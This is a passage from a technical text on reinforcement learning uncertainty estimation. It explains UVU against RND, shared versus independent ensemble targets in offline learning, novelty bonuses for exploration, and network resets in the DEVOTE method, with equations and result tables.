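Ordinary RND would miss this. It measures whether x itself is unfamiliar, and x₁ is in the training set. Universal value-function uncertainties (UVU) keep the design of RND, a trained network u and a fixed random network g, and change what u learns. The fixed network supplies an artificial reward,

r_g = g(x) − γg(x′),

and u learns values from it by TD learning. By construction, g is a correct value function for this reward. If the data cover everything the policy will do, u recovers g and the error is zero. If they do not, other functions satisfy the same equations and u generally ends up at one of them.

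Suppose the data from a chain of states come from always choosing action a, and we evaluate a policy that first chooses b in the third state. The data don't include b there, so u keeps its random initial value for that state and action. At the second state, u learns r_g plus γ times this value, so its error is γ times the error at the third state. At the first state, the error is γ² times as large. With γ = 0.7, the squared errors at the second and first states are 49% and 24% of the squared error at the third. RND's uncertainty would be zero at both, since the data contain action a in each. UVU is "universal" because its networks also take a description of the policy as an input, so one model covers many policies. In a neural version of the chain, with policies that choose b more or less often, one UVU model with 128 outputs and an ensemble of 128 value networks showed the same pattern of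 uncertainty.

The match is exact in the NTK limit. Substituting r_g into the TD solution shows that u − g evolves like the starting function of an ordinary value network trained with zero rewards. The equivalence Zanger and colleagues proved for RND therefore also holds here, with an ensemble of value networks in place of an ensemble of ordinary networks.

The experiments used an offline task, in which the agent learns only from a fixed log of data. The agent has to open a door of a given colour in a small grid world. The policy that produced the log was competent when the door was on the south or west wall and acted on a random value function otherwise. At the start of an episode, the agent may reject four of six colours, and it then receives a task with one of the remaining two. A good estimate of value uncertainty lets it reject tasks it cannot learn from the log. The table gives the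 average return for three maximum grid sizes.

| Method | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3, with randomised priors | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15, with randomised priors | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35, with randomised priors | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

A single UVU model matched an ensemble of 35 networks. RND did worse than rejecting at random, although a version that adds its novelty signal as a prior on the value came close to the ensemble of 15. Most combinations of task and grid occur somewhere in the log, so novelty is a poor guide to which tasks the agent can do. The returns are those of the best policy found during training, which overstates every method's performance. The agents also used random batches, a slowly updated copy of the network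 for the targets, and next actions chosen by current value. The theorem covers none of these, so the table shows that the method is useful but not that it computes the ensemble variance.

### Independent targets in offline learning

Unlike an exploring agent, an agent that learns from a fixed log should avoid actions whose value is uncertain, because it cannot try them. A common approach is to train an ensemble of value networks and have the policy maximise their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Many algorithms also use this pessimistic value to compute a single TD target for all members. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that sharing the target can turn the penalty into a bonus.

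"Why So Pessimistic?" analyses repeated regression in the NTK limit, where each round fits the networks fully to targets computed from the previous round. Let C = Θ(X′,X)Θ(X,X)⁻¹, which carries corrections from the observed pairs to the next pairs, and let e = f₀(X′) − Cf₀(X), the part of a member's random initial function that remains at the next pairs after fitting. If each member computes its own targets, its deviation after many rounds is (I + γC + γ²C² + …)e, and the penalty is the standard deviation of that sum. If the members share a target, the penalty is (I + γC + γ²C² + …) applied to the standard deviations of e. This second penalty can be negative, unlike a standard deviation, because C can have negative entries, just as Θ is negative at 120° in the ReLU example.

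Suppose there are two next pairs, with standard deviations 0.2 and 1, and the only non-zero entry of C is −0.5, from the second pair to the first. With γ = 0.9, the shared-target penalty at the first pair is 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25, so the "pessimistic" value is higher than the mean. With independent targets and uncorrelated deviations, the penalty is √(0.2² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.49.

Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random datasets with linear value functions. In 221 of them, the shared target gave a bonus at one or more state-action pairs while the iteration was stable. They then tested their algorithm, which keeps the targets separate, on tasks where a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze using a log of undirected runs. The scores are roughly the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

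| Maze and type of log | Best earlier method listed | 4 networks | 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Ensembles of 4 and of 64 both failed these mazes completely when they used shared targets, although the programs for shared and independent targets differ by only two lines of code. On easier locomotion tasks, taking the minimum over four members as a shared target worked as well as using independent targets, but with 64 members it was clearly worse on 7 of 12 settings.

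The agents subtracted four or eight standard deviations, with the multiple tuned for each maze, so the raw ensemble variance was not usable directly as an error bar. When the logged data were narrow, the agents also needed an extra penalty on actions outside the data. Ensembles that share hidden layers and differ only in their output weights take less compute, but they were unreliable on the mazes. This is probably because their outputs share learned features. In the NTK limit such outputs are independent, and UVU depends on that independence.

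### Novelty bonuses in games

An agent that can collect new data usually explores by adding an uncertainty estimate to its reward. TD learning then spreads this bonus backwards, so the agent values actions that lead to unfamiliar states several steps later. In 2018, Burda and colleagues used the RND error as the bonus and made the method well known with their results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent that acts at random almost never scores. Their agent was the first to beat the average human score on the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and it sometimes completed the first level.

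Zanger and colleagues tested contextual similarity distillation in VizDoom, a first-person 3D game. The agent has to find one spot in a maze and gets no reward until it does. They used three starting points at increasing distances from that spot, with ten random seeds each. They compared the method with RND, an agent without a bonus, and two ensemble methods with randomised priors, one that samples a member and one that weighs expected loss against information gained. Only contextual similarity distillation reached the goal in every run. RND came closest. The middle distance was the hardest, perhaps because that starting point lies in a side arm of the maze.

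The comparison has two limits. Zanger and colleagues tuned every method's settings on the hardest maze, which is also part of the test. The weight of the bonus, which controls how strongly the estimate of unfamiliarity affects the agent, also followed a schedule set by hand. It fell from 0.1 to 0.01 over 3.3 million frames for their method and from 1 to 0.01 for RND.

### When the data keep changing

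The closed-form results all assume a fixed training set, but an exploring agent keeps adding data. In the NTK limit, a network trained on part of the data and then on all of it ends at the same function as if it had trained on all of it from the start. This is because the weights can only move along the gradients at the training inputs, and only one point reachable that way fits all the data. The result holds as long as the agent keeps its old data, trains to convergence and still has its initial features. Real agents discard old data and train for only a few steps between observations. Their policies also change, which changes X′ and therefore the targets. Zanger and colleagues call the effect of such a data stream on training an open problem and suggest resetting the networks from time to time.

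*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, September 2026) provides evidence for resets. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, the share of nearly inactive hidden units grew during training until the agent stopped reaching new places. Periodically mixing fresh random weights into the exploring parts of the agent prevented this, and with stronger mixing the agent explored more of the maze.

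Ensembles with randomised priors have two other faults. First, when the fixed function was a random ReLU network, the members' disagreement collapsed between clusters of training points. The disagreement remained when the fixed function was built from random cosines, which approximates the RBF kernel, in line with what D'Angelo and Henning saw on two-dimensional data. The second fault arises in TD learning. If each member is f + g with g fixed, the trainable part f learns values for the reward r + γg(x′) − g(x), which is the real reward minus the artificial reward of UVU. This artificial reward is a signal in UVU, but it is noise for a network that is also learning the task. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore train one network on the real reward, a second to cancel g on visited pairs, and a third to propagate what remains of g back through time.

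DEVOTE combines these changes with optimism. In a comparison with RND and with sampling from an ensemble with randomised priors, all methods used the same underlying learning algorithm and five seeds. In three environments without rewards, RND helped on two but failed in a spiral maze, while ensemble sampling did well in that maze but gave little benefit elsewhere. DEVOTE matched the best method on one of these environments and visited more states than any other method on the other two. It also earned the highest return on two simulated robot tasks where easy rewards lead into a dead end.

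The version that worked best no longer estimates an ensemble variance. It propagates the absolute value of each remaining error back through time, so errors along a path add up, whereas errors of opposite sign partly cancel in a value ensemble. Diaz-Bone and colleagues give no guarantee that the result is calibrated, and they tested it only on agents that receive a short list of state variables, not images.
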